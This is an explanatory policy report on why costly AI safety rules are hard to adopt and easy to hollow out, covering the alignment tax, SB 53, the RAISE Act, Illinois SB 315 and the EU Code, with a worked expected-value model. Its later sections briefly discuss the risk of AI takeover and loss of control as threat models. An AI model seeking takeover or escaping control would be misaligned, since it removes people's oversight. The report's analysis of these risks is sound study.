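# Costly AI Safety Requirements and the Risk of Compliance in Name Only

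## What makes an AI safety requirement expensive, and how can it lose its effect?

An AI safety requirement obliges an AI developer to take a safety measure or to refrain from something. Some requirements are laws, and others are commitments in a company's own published policy. A company may only have to publish a document on a website, or it may have to test a model for weeks, run monitoring software alongside it, or keep it off the market. The heaviest requirements fall on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models.

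Implementers are the organizations that put a requirement into practice. The developer does most of this work, and auditors, the bodies that write technical standards and the agency that enforces the rule do the rest. This creates a conflict of interest, because the implementer with the most control over how a requirement works in practice is usually also the one that pays for it. Legislators or company boards may never adopt an expensive requirement, or they may adopt it and the implementers may then make it ineffective. A cheap requirement is easier to pass but may require very little of developers, who can also comply with it only on paper.

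### The safety tax

A safe system may take more money, time or computing power than an unsafe one, or perform worse. This burden is usually called the safety tax, or alignment tax. An aligned system, roughly, is one that tries to do what people want of it. Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, split the tax into three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, a post that circulated in January 2023. A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with the unaligned model. A development tax is what the developer spends on alignment in researchers' time, computing power and pay for the people who rate the model's answers. A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time that this work adds before release.

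Leike's examples came mostly from InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. The training lowered the language model's scores on some standard tests of question answering and translation. OpenAI recovered most of that loss by mixing in the kind of text GPT-3 was first trained on. Collecting examples, training, gathering human ratings and testing took about nine months for GPT-3, and Leike thought it could take three once the team could reuse its data and code. His "pretty rough" guess was that developing InstructGPT cost 5 to 20% as much as developing GPT-3.

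An aligned model can also need extra computing to make up for lost performance. Suppose it matches the old standard only by answering every question twice and keeping the better answer. Each answer then takes twice the computing, a tax of 100%. If only a tenth of tasks need extra attempts, and those need four attempts instead of one, the overhead is 30%. (Leike's post gives 40% because it includes the first attempt, which the model would have made anyway.) Both examples are hypothetical.

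GPT-3 is long out of date, but the kinds of cost still behave differently. Leike expected most of the development tax to stay the same whatever the size of the model, so it would shrink as a share of the budget as models get bigger. Computing overhead recurs with every answer the company sells. The cost of delay depends on what the company could have earned in the meantime, and it can be large. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release because of the model's skill at finding security holes in software, and gave it only to a limited set of vetted organisations. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 comparison of AI laws from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that no authority could have compelled this decision.

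The alignment tax is sometimes negative. On average, people who compared answers preferred those of a small InstructGPT model to those of a plain GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size, because the plain model had not been trained to help them. Leike adds that this comparison leaves out content restrictions, which may make a model less useful when it refuses legitimate requests.

Competition makes a positive tax hard to accept. Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a market where customers can easily switch suppliers. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with more cautious safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, and these competitors saw wider adoption. The products also differed in other ways, so this is weak evidence, but the mechanism is plausible. A monopolist would face some of the same pressure, since a delayed or less capable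 product earns less even without competitors.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, included the tax in a map of the field he presented in a 2019 talk, *AI alignment landscape*. The EA Forum's entry on the term credits him with distinguishing two responses. One is to pay the tax, by persuading individual developers to bear it or helping groups of them coordinate so that they all do. The other is to reduce it, by researching algorithms that are easier to align or making existing ones easier to align. A safety requirement is a way to get developers to pay the tax. Technical research can make the same requirement cheaper to meet, which is one reason not to treat its cost as fixed.

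### What the law demands now

California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act already bind frontier developers. The EU's Code of Practice describes one way to comply with the Act, and companies that decline to sign it, as Meta did, must show compliance by other means. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, though the main duties in the Illinois law begin a year later. The state laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and apply most duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The EU's computing threshold is 10²⁵ operations.

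All four sets of rules are based on the safety framework, a document in which the developer says how it will test for severe risks and what safeguards it will apply. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, summarises the duties under all four. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Latham & Watkins, compares the three state laws. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives examples of the EU's sanctions.

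| Rules | Start | Cheap duties: publish and report | Costlier duties: test, mitigate, hold back | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Safety framework; report with each new model; quarterly summaries of risks from internal use; serious incidents within 15 days | Follow the developer's own framework, including its mitigations and security | Up to $1 million per violation |
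| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | As California, with a more detailed framework and incidents within 72 hours | As California | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 | As California, with incidents within 72 hours | As California, plus a yearly independent audit | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| EU Code of Practice | 2 August 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Framework and model reports to the EU's AI Office; serious incidents within 2 to 15 days | Assess and mitigate risks and justify why the rest is acceptable; meet a security goal; outside evaluation of most new frontier models | Requests for information, access to models, recalls |

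The publishing and reporting duties take some staff time, but very little for companies of this size. Latham & Watkins tell clients who already comply in California and New York that Illinois will require no significant new spending for more than a year. The low cost was partly intended, since the findings in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) give the aim as "more transparency".

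The costlier duties are harder to define, because the state laws do not fix how much mitigation is enough. Under the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large developer must describe how it applies mitigations and how it reviews their adequacy before deciding to deploy a model, and must then comply with what it wrote. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, stress that such commitments are legally binding in California too. So a developer whose framework promises to hold back a dangerous model takes on a more expensive legal duty than one whose framework promises less. The EU Code is more demanding and includes a recommendation that evaluators get at least twenty working days to examine a model before release, but developers still set out in their own frameworks how they decide which risks are acceptable.

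### How a requirement weakens

A requirement is hollowed out when it stays formally in force but loses most of its effect. This can happen through narrow interpretation, nominal compliance, weak enforcement, delay or revision. Legislators can also weaken a requirement before they adopt it or repeal it afterwards, and the effect on safety may be much the same.

Larkfield is an invented frontier AI developer. A legislator proposes that before releasing any new model, a developer must give an outside team sixty days to find out whether the model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. The developer must then hold the model back until its safeguards block such help. Two months without sales of its newest model would cost Larkfield, say, $200 million.

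The earliest way a requirement can lose its effect is by being diluted before adoption. Suppose a committee changes the sixty days to "adequate time" and makes the outside team optional, as long as the developer discloses whether it used one. Larkfield can then comply fully and honestly at almost no cost. Something similar happened in New York. According to CSIS, early versions of the RAISE Act required outside evaluation and forbade developers to deploy high-risk models, but the final text dropped both duties. California's legislators likewise added an outside-evaluation duty to SB 53 and later removed it. Cost does not explain every cut, since New York also dropped whistleblower protections, which CSIS describes as cheap and highly effective.

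Suppose instead that the rule passes unchanged. It applies to "new" models, and Larkfield's lawyers decide that the next release is an update of last year's model, which an outside team has already tested. Real rules leave room for such narrow readings. The RAISE Act requires each developer to explain how it determines when a model is "substantially modified enough to require disclosures", and the EU Code waives outside evaluation for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer". Such clauses also have a legitimate use, since nobody gains from two months of tests on a trivial update.

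Nominal compliance means meeting the letter of a requirement without producing the intended safety. Here Larkfield accepts that its model is new and brings in an outside team for the full sixty days. But it gives the team only the ordinary chat interface, no engineers to help, and a list of questions that the model already refuses. The team finds nothing and nobody learns any more about the danger, but Larkfield has met every clause when it files the report and releases the model.

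An audit may not catch this. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must say whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the duties to write, follow and report on its framework. METR notes that the law does not direct the auditor to judge whether the models are safe. A developer with a thin framework could therefore pass the audit by following it faithfully.

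If enforcement is weak, Larkfield may not even need to appear to comply. It cuts the test to a week. The agency has four employees, none of whom can rerun the test, and the largest fine for a first violation is $1 million, while the shorter test saves Larkfield well over $100 million. Larkfield is hypothetical, but the fine is realistic. New York and Illinois cap the fine for a first violation at $1 million, which is 0.2% of the revenue at which a company comes under the heavier duties. In both states, only the attorney general can sue for it. A company may still fear the publicity of a lawsuit more than the fine.

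Postponement can keep a requirement from having any effect. The legislature moves the start date back by a year, and then by another, while Larkfield releases three generations of models without the test. A late start does not always weaken a requirement. Illinois signed its law in July 2026 and gave developers until January 2028 to have their frameworks and audits in place. Latham & Watkins expect few firms to be qualified for the audits in the short term, so an earlier date might have produced worse audits. But the risks are present in the meantime, and eighteen months is a long time in a field that moves this quickly.

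Finally, legislators can revise or repeal a rule. After two years without an incident, the legislature cites that record and cuts Larkfield's sixty days to ten. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and an amendment replaced its text before it took effect. According to *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the amendment cut the maximum fines by 90%, leaving $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. The core transparency duties remained largely intact. A company can revise its own framework without a legislative vote, though in New York it must publish any material change, with a justification, within thirty days.

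Outsiders can follow some of this through public records of bills, amendments and start dates. But narrow readings and nominal compliance happen mostly inside the company, where even a regulator may struggle to tell whether a test is meaningful.

### Why cost counts twice

A costly requirement is harder to adopt, because developers lobby against it and legislators worry about driving business away. A cheaper one is easier to adopt but may demand too little to matter. If a costly requirement passes anyway, developers have a stronger motive to comply in name only, because faking compliance saves them roughly what honest compliance would have cost, minus the cost of the pretence. Larkfield would save nearly $200 million this way, while a company that only has to post a document on its website would save almost nothing.

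Cost makes a requirement less likely to be adopted and, if it is adopted, reduces how much of its intended effect remains after developers implement it. The two effects multiply. Suppose a strict version of a rule is half as likely to be adopted as a mild version, and half as large a share of its intended effect would remain after implementation. The strict version would then have to do four times as much good as the mild one, when followed faithfully, to have the same expected benefit.

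The dilemma is less severe than this suggests, for two reasons. First, Leike's argument about competition applies to companies that pay the tax while their competitors do not, and a law that binds all of them removes much of that disadvantage, provided they all actually pay. If one developer complies in name only, the honest ones again carry a cost that a competitor has escaped, which gives them a motive to cut corners too. Second, cost is a poor measure of stringency, meaning how much a requirement demands of those who follow it faithfully. Whistleblower protections are cheap and may do a good deal, while an expensive test can be badly designed and find nothing.

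American state legislators have so far mostly chosen requirements that cost developers little. CSIS describes their bills as converging on "narrower disclosure requirements rather than substantive obligations". Among enacted laws, the Illinois audit requirement is the main exception. Legislators leave the expensive decisions, such as how much to mitigate risks and when to hold a model back, to frameworks that developers write and may rewrite.

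## How would one calculate whether the benefit outweighs the risk?

Calculation can partly settle whether legislators are right to prefer cheap requirements. The usual method is to find the expected value by assigning a number to each possible outcome, multiplying it by the outcome's probability, and adding up the results. For a safety requirement, the main outcomes are that nobody adopts it, that developers follow it faithfully, or that they comply in name only.

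Government economists already allow for imperfect compliance. In its guidelines for economic analyses, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2024) advises analysts to estimate costs and benefits under full compliance and, where they have evidence for it, under partial compliance too. For a 2008 rule on lead paint in renovations, the agency assumed 75% compliance, based on the construction industry's record under earlier workplace safety rules.

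An AI requirement that companies follow in name only could make things worse, whereas a contractor who ignores the lead rule mostly leaves things as they were. Regulators and the public may relax because they believe the AI requirement works. The model below, an illustration made for this report with invented numbers, therefore counts false assurance as a separate harm.

### The model

The model has seven inputs:

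- a is the chance that legislators (or a company's board) adopt the requirement.
- h is the chance that implementers hollow it out once it is in force.
- B is the benefit if developers follow it faithfully, and C is the cost of doing so.
- R is the part of the benefit that survives hollowing out.
- F is the harm of false assurance.
- k is the cost of nominal compliance, such as lawyers, reports and token tests.

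Expected value = a[(1 − h)(B − C) + h(R − F − k)]

The first term in the brackets covers faithful compliance and the second covers hollowing out. If nobody adopts the requirement, the value is zero.

A rule's benefits and risks are measured against what would have happened without it, which the EPA calls the baseline. Developers take some precautions anyway, as Anthropic did with Mythos, so the benefit of a rule against releasing models like Mythos would come only from the releases it prevented.

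The requirement breaks even with having none when the terms in the brackets add up to zero. Solving for h gives

h* = (B − C) / ((B − C) + (F + k − R))

If B is larger than C, the requirement is worth having when h is below h\*. The numerator of h\* is the gain when the rule works, and F + k − R is the net loss when it is hollow. If R is at least as large as F + k, there is no net loss, so hollowing out alone cannot make the requirement worse than having no requirement.

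The chance of adoption, a, does not appear in the break-even formula because it multiplies everything in the brackets. It changes the size of the expected value but not whether it is positive, so a bill with a 5% chance of passing can still be worthwhile.

*CENTRY* (2026), a mathematical framework for monitoring and regulating AI risk, contains a condition of the same form. Regulation lowers expected risk if its chance of working is high enough. The threshold depends on how much risk falls when the regulation works and how much risk can grow when it does not. According to the paper, the chance that regulation works "must be independently established", because good predictions of risk do not show that the regulation reduces it.

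### A costly rule and a cheap one

Suppose a legislator can back either of two bills. The costly one would require developers to test each model at length and hold back the dangerous ones, while the cheap one would mostly require them to publish documents.

| | Costly rule | Cheap rule |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of adoption (a) | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Chance of hollowing out (h) | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Benefit if followed (B) | 100 | 30 |
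| Cost if followed (C) | 20 | 2 |
| Benefit that survives (R) | 10 | 5 |
| False assurance (F) | 15 | 15 |
| Nominal compliance (k) | 5 | 1 |
| Value once adopted | 35 | 16.3 |
| Expected value | 10.5 | 13.0 |

The costly rule is worth 80 if developers follow it and −10 if they comply in name only. If the two outcomes are equally likely, its expected value is 35, which a 30% chance of adoption reduces to 10.5. The cheap rule is worth 28 or −11, with an expected value of 16.3, or about 13.0 after accounting for the chance of adoption. The cheap rule is slightly better overall, even though the costly one is worth more than twice as much once it is law.

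The costly rule is still far better than nothing. It is worth having as long as h is below 80/90, or about 0.89. Its expected value is higher than the cheap rule's only if 0.3(80 − 90h) exceeds 13.04, which requires h to be below about 0.41. The adoption chances affect this comparison because they differ between the two bills.

The odds of adoption matter less late in the process. If both bills reach a final vote and either would pass, the legislator can ignore a and compare the bills' values once adopted. The costly rule is then better if h is below about 0.71. Someone who puts h at 0.5 could reasonably campaign for the cheap bill early on and vote for the costly one at the final vote.

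The cheap rule's lead is also fragile. With h still at 0.5, the two rules would tie if the costly rule's chance of adoption were 37% instead of 30%, and few people can predict a legislature that precisely. The EPA calls such values switch points and recommends reporting them so that readers can judge whether the true value is likely to be higher or lower.

### When the danger arrives

A single value of h doesn't show when a rule is hollowed out. Suppose the risk of this happening is constant, at a rate of 0.2 a year. The chance that the rule is still intact after t years is e^(−0.2t), which is 82% after one year, 55% after three, 37% after five and 14% after ten. If the rule is meant to prevent a single catastrophe, it has to be intact when the danger arrives, even if it has worked for years before then.

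At this rate the costly rule is better than nothing if the danger comes within about eleven years. It is better than the cheap rule only if the danger comes within about two and a half years, if the cheap rule's h stays at 0.3. (The cheap rule would probably decay too, so the second figure is rough.)

A rule that fails late also costs more than one that fails early. Suppose developers pay the costly rule's C of 20 in five yearly instalments of 4, or its k of 5 in instalments of 1. A rule that is hollow from the start is worth −10, as before. If developers comply honestly for four years, and the rule becomes hollow in the fifth and the catastrophe comes that year, they have spent 17 and the total is −22.

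Forecasts of the danger date have moved closer. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They use the term to mean, roughly, that a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, a round-up that also covers many sceptics. Past forecasts give some reason to take early dates seriously. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that most groups had expected slower progress, with company leaders the main exception.

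If the danger is a year away, hollowing out at 0.2 a year matters fairly little and delay matters a lot. In that case, the model's *a* has to mean the chance that a rule is in force in time. Illinois's audits start in January 2028, which would be too late for a danger that arrives in 2027. If the danger is ten years away, somebody has to keep a strict rule intact for a decade after it is adopted.

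The constant rate is a simplification. LSE (2015), a London School of Economics blog post, charts repeals by the US Congress from 1877 to 2012 and shows that they come in spikes. Repeals rise when the majority party is ideologically unified and when it has just regained control after a long time in the minority. Repeal is only one way a rule can lose its effect, but the pattern suggests that an AI rule may be fairly safe for some years and then at serious risk after one election.

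The risk may also grow with time. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models an agreement between rival powers to pause frontier AI. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheats can reach the frozen frontier sooner, leaving the others less time to respond. In one example, cooperation can be sustained only through month 18.9. A domestic rule has a government to enforce it, but it could face a similar problem if secret training runs become cheaper.

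The EPA notes that firms are more likely to choose easily reversible compliance methods if they expect a rule to be loosened. Larkfield, for example, might hire testers on short contracts instead of building the tests into how it develops models, which would make the rule easier to abandon later.

### The cost of a failed attempt

The calculation so far leaves out the losses from a failed bill. Its supporters use up money and political capital, and opponents may organise against the next bill. If these losses total L, the expected value falls by (1 − a)L. The reduction is larger for the costly rule because it fails more often.

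With L at 5, the expected value of the costly rule falls from 10.5 to 7.0, and that of the cheap rule falls from 13.0 to 12.0. The costly rule now needs an h below about 0.31, instead of 0.41, to come out ahead. If L is 15, the costly rule's expected value is zero. The chance of adoption now also matters when comparing a rule with having no requirement, because if adoption is unlikely, the expected harm from failure can exceed the expected benefit from success.

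But a bill that fails in its strict form can still pass in a weaker one, as the RAISE Act did. Suppose half of the failed attempts at the costly rule end with the cheap rule becoming law. That adds 0.7 × 0.5 × 16.3, or about 5.7, and brings the costly bill's total to 16.2 before any backlash. Asking for the strict version first would then be the better strategy. Whether failed bills mostly provoke backlash or mostly become weaker laws therefore matters at least as much as the exact size of C.

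### Which inputs can anyone estimate?

C is the easiest to estimate. Developers know roughly what a test or a month's delay costs them, though they have a reason to exaggerate. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites one estimate that complying with the EU AI Act could make up as much as 17% of an AI system's total expense, and another that it could cost up to €400,000 for some types of system. Neither figure helps much in estimating the cost of holding back a frontier model. An analyst can estimate k the same way as C, and can roughly estimate a from the record of similar bills.

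To estimate h for an industry with no regulatory history, the EPA advises looking at how similar firms behaved under similar rules. The text of the rule also helps. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, discusses a framework that would make developers submit models to CAISI, a US government testing centre, before release. CAISI could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if it missed a deadline. The paper concludes that the rule would constrain developers only in proportion to CAISI's capacity, so an analyst could learn a good deal about h from the size of its staff. Penalties also affect h.

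However, an average compliance rate can be misleading. The EPA warns that firms may choose not to comply where compliance costs are high, and that this could change the sign of a rule's net benefits. In AI, the highest costs may fall on the developer with the most capable model, because it loses the most by waiting. If two of three developers comply but the one with the dangerous model does not, most of B is lost.

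B is much harder to calculate. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) recommends measuring misuse risks by expected harm. Analysts would break a risk into scenarios, separate the harm AI adds from the harm that would happen without it, and use indicators such as benchmark scores to set the numbers in a risk model. A rule's B would be the amount by which it reduces expected harm. This seems workable for fraud or cyberattacks, where analysts can check parts of the model against real incidents.

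For a loss of control over AI, the numbers are judgments. In a worked example from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, full-speed development carries a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover. The chance falls to around 40% under a regime in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses these figures in an economic model but states that they are not estimates. It also tries a lower case, in which the regime reduces the chance from 25% to 10%.

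The reduction is 35 percentage points in the first case and 15 in the second. If a B of 100 stands for 35 points, then 15 points is a B of about 43. With its other inputs unchanged, the costly rule's expected value falls from 10.5 to about 2. Scaled the same way, the cheap rule's expected value falls to about 3.4. Both rules lose most of their value, but their ranking stays the same.

The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that governments should not use these probabilities. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids with physics, but forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither comparable past events nor a reliable theory. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median specialist forecaster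 put it at 0.38%. The experts' high estimates were at least 100 times the specialist forecasters' low ones.

The model cannot resolve a disagreement that large. At an h of 0.5, the costly rule needs a B above 30 to be worthwhile, so someone who thinks B is 1 should oppose it whatever the other inputs are. The essay is also right that a government owes the public reasons when it imposes costs, and an invented probability is a poor reason. But rejecting the rule also relies on a guess that B is small.

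Even low risk estimates can justify a large expense because so many lives are at stake. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. In most scenarios in Jones's model, spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is justified even if the welfare of future generations is given no weight. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) supports spending 10% of consumption a year or more, using a risk at the very bottom of the range of AI experts' estimates.

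One percent of American GDP is roughly $300 billion, about 1,500 times what the sixty-day test would cost Larkfield. Both papers deal with spending that actually reduces the risk, and Jones adds that the justified amount depends on how effective the spending is. If they are even roughly right, C will seldom make a frontier safety rule a bad idea for society. A high cost does harm mainly by lowering a and raising h.

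R and F are guesses too, but break-even analysis shows how much they matter. With the other inputs as in the table, F, the harm from false assurance, would have to reach 85 before the costly rule became worse than no rule. That is almost as much harm as the rule would prevent if everyone followed it. F should include lost alternatives as well as complacency, since the AI Futures Project warns that a poorly implemented regime could crowd out approaches that are harder to game. If a rule followed in name only blocked another rule worth 35, F would rise from 15 to 50, still well below 85.

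### If the harm is irreversible

With ordinary harms, legislators often repair a hollow rule after an accident exposes it. Suppose that repair recovers 40 points of the costly rule's lost benefit. R is then 50 instead of 10, a hollow rule is worth 30 instead of −10, and hollowing out can no longer make the rule worse than none. After an irreversible catastrophe, nobody can make the repair, so R stays low. The AI Futures Project argues that enforcement through checks after the fact does not work when a single failure is irreversible and unacceptable, so assessors have to judge the risk in advance.

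Irreversible harm also raises the stakes. As B, R and F grow together, C and k become negligible, and the costly rule's break-even against nothing rises from 0.89 to about 0.95. Its break-even against the cheap rule rises from 0.41 to only about 0.50. So enormous stakes are a strong argument for having some rule, but a much weaker one for choosing the costly rule if it is less likely to pass and easier to follow in name only.

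The EPA says that postponing an irreversible decision until better information arrives has an option value, which should be weighed against the protection lost in the meantime. For AI, option value mostly favours acting early, because a legislature can repeal a rule but cannot undo a catastrophe. But some costs of a rule are also hard to reverse. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI policy, objects that strict precaution could drive AI development to places with less oversight and delay the technology's benefits. Developers that move abroad may not return when the rule is repealed, and in the meantime their models could be more dangerous than if they had stayed.

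## Does a high cost keep AI safety requirements from being adopted?

The calculation above used invented chances of adoption, 30% for the costly rule and 80% for the cheap one, but the legislative record suggests that costly rules are less likely to be adopted. Since 2024, American state legislators have removed most of the expensive duties from AI bills before they became law. But cost doesn't explain every outcome. New York also dropped a cheap duty, and in June 2026 the federal government imposed a very expensive restriction without a new law.

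### The cost of being careful alone

Suppose Larkfield has two equally advanced rivals, and the company that comes out ahead wins a commercial prize worth $50 billion. Each of the three companies has a one in three chance. Larkfield then runs its sixty-day test voluntarily, which puts it two months behind. In the contest formula from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, each month of lead multiplies a company's odds against a rival by about 1.08. Larkfield's chance of winning falls from 33.3% to 30.1%, a loss worth about $1.6 billion, or eight times the $200 million it gives up in sales.

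If a law makes all three companies run the test, they all finish two months later, and Larkfield's chance goes back to one in three. Only the direct cost is left. (The prize is invented and the 1.08 comes from a calibration, not from data on real companies. If being first matters more than this, the loss is larger.)

A developer has a second reason to do too little. Larkfield bears the burden of its own caution, but a lower risk of catastrophe also benefits its rivals, who give up nothing. In the paper's main case, a racing lab accepts another month of delay only if it removes 33 times as much risk as labs setting a common pace would require. That case assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. If the chance is 25%, the multiple is about seven.

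A lab that slows down alone also reduces the risk fairly little. When one of the three labs slows to the pace they would choose jointly, the other two cut the share of computing power they spend on capability research from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. It would fall to 6% if all three slowed down.

### Why developers might want a common rule

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds humans at a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of "doom" but delays AGI's arrival. When more firms share the same total resources, more of the total goes to speed, and AGI, if it arrives, is more likely to lead to doom.

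When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they race to achieve AGI even though achieving it has a negative expected value for them. In an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

For example, suppose a firm thinks its rivals' race carries a 30% chance of a catastrophe in which it would lose 100. If it stays out, its expected loss is 30. If it joins, the risk rises to 32%, but it has a one in five chance of a prize worth 40 if there is no catastrophe. Its expected loss is then about 26.6, so it joins, even though it would be better off if nobody raced.

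Self-interest alone could lead such a firm to support a rule that binds everyone. This may help explain what happened in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing frontier development. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, note that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. They also cite critics who say that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of established firms.

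Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues consider four kinds of policy: reducing the number of firms, regulating their resources, helping them make binding commitments, and adding a cautious public developer. Each can help in some circumstances. Limiting resources such as computing power always delays AGI, but it makes doom less likely only when many firms compete. With few firms, it can make doom more likely, because they would have spent some of the lost resources on safety.

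Models differ on how rivals respond when a single firm makes a binding commitment to slow down. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect rivals to slow down too if the commitment is credible. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the response depends on the size of the prize. If the prize is small compared with what every lab keeps anyway, rivals speed up slightly when one lab slows a little. In *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, quevivasbien describes another danger, based on a model built with Robert Trager and Nicholas Emery-Xu. Safety can be especially poor when one developer is only slightly ahead, because those behind may cut safety to catch up.

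### When rivals hold back without a law

Competition doesn't always make firms race to develop AI. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed rate. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, a disaster becomes possible, and it would permanently end both firms' profits. Both firms race when the risk is low, but when it is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and firms that care only about profit can hold back without government intervention.

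At intermediate levels of risk, both racing and restraint are equilibria, so each firm would hold back if it expected the other to. A law might then work mostly by leading each firm to expect restraint from the other, which should be easier than forcing unwilling firms to comply. But the model has only two firms, and each can see what the other is doing. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their internal capabilities for a while, as AI companies do.

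Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, reach a similar result for the decision to release a model. Each of two firms can release immediately or test first. When the technology is less likely to be unsafe, the firms race to release it prematurely. When the risk is higher, there is too little early release because each firm waits to learn from the other's experience. At still higher risk, neither firm releases early. Choi and colleagues argue that direct regulation may be justified because governments have few ways to reduce the advantage of moving first. They assume that firms can withdraw an unsafe product before it does further harm, so their results may not apply to an irreversible catastrophe.

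In both models, the firms know how large the risk is. Real developers disagree about it, and a developer that thinks the risk is negligible has little reason to accept any safety tax, even if it has no competitors.

### When cost is a poor guide

*Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, a post by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, is about how safety advocates can predict which measures a company will take. It distinguishes two situations that are easy to confuse.

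In the simpler situation, the developer shares the advocate's aims but is in a hurry, perhaps because a reckless competitor is a year behind. It will choose the measures that reduce risk most for a given cost. A company with different priorities can end up with the same measures if, say, its employees can threaten to quit. The company agrees to changes up to some total cost, and the employees choose which ones. In both cases, cheaper safety techniques lead fairly directly to more safety.

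A company under pressure from regulators, the public or poorly informed staff tries to satisfy them. Suppose Larkfield can install internal monitoring that cuts a risk by three percentage points for $50 million, or hire outside reviewers whose work cuts it by one point for $100 million. The monitoring reduces the risk six times as much per dollar, but outsiders can't easily tell whether it works, while the reviewers produce a signed report. If Larkfield mainly wants to calm a legislative committee, it might well pay for the reviewers.

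Redwood still considers cost an important predictor of political feasibility, though cost may not account for most of it. Other factors include how easy a demand is to understand, which groups happen to like it and how well outsiders can verify it.

A law could in principle restore the efficient choice by capping the total risk a company may impose and letting the company choose how to stay under the cap. Redwood doubts that this would work. The post's author expects companies to run something like a 10 or 20% annual risk of AI takeover, and thinks governments that believed such figures would do something much more drastic than set a cap. If a company showed it was under a legal limit, the author would doubt the risk assessment.

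Legislators would most likely cut the most expensive duties if cost alone decided what they adopt. But some costly duties are likely to survive if it also matters how visible and verifiable they are, because voters and officials can see what they are getting.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's SB 1047 was the most demanding of the American frontier AI bills. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), developers would have had to submit safety plans to the attorney general, who could have held them liable for harm or imminent threats to public safety. They would also have needed the ability to shut their models down, and Digital Trends quotes a clause requiring this ability before training began. CSIS adds that the bill would have put duties on companies that rent out computing power. Experts told CSIS that even firm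 European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome at the time.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he wrote that the bill could create "a false sense of security" by covering only the largest and most expensive models, since smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. Earlier that month, he had told a software conference that the bill could have a "chilling effect on the industry", according to ABC News' *California governor vetoes bill to create first-in-nation AI safety measures*.

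A year later Newsom signed SB 53, by the same senator, Scott Wiener. CSIS's comparison shows which duties survived there and in the two later state laws:

| Duty | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, final | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Protect whistleblowers | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Outside audit or evaluation | Yes | Optional | Optional | Yes |
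| Be able to shut models down | Yes | No | No | No |
| Duties for computing providers | Yes | No | No | No |

The objection about small models doesn't explain why Newsom accepted the second bill, SB 53, which also covers only the largest models and applies most of its duties only to companies with high revenue. Legislators dropped a clause that would have required the attorney general to report to them if smaller developers posed a substantial catastrophic risk. SB 53 was broader in one respect, since it added loss of control to the risks covered, but the clearest difference between the bills is that SB 53 demanded much less of developers.

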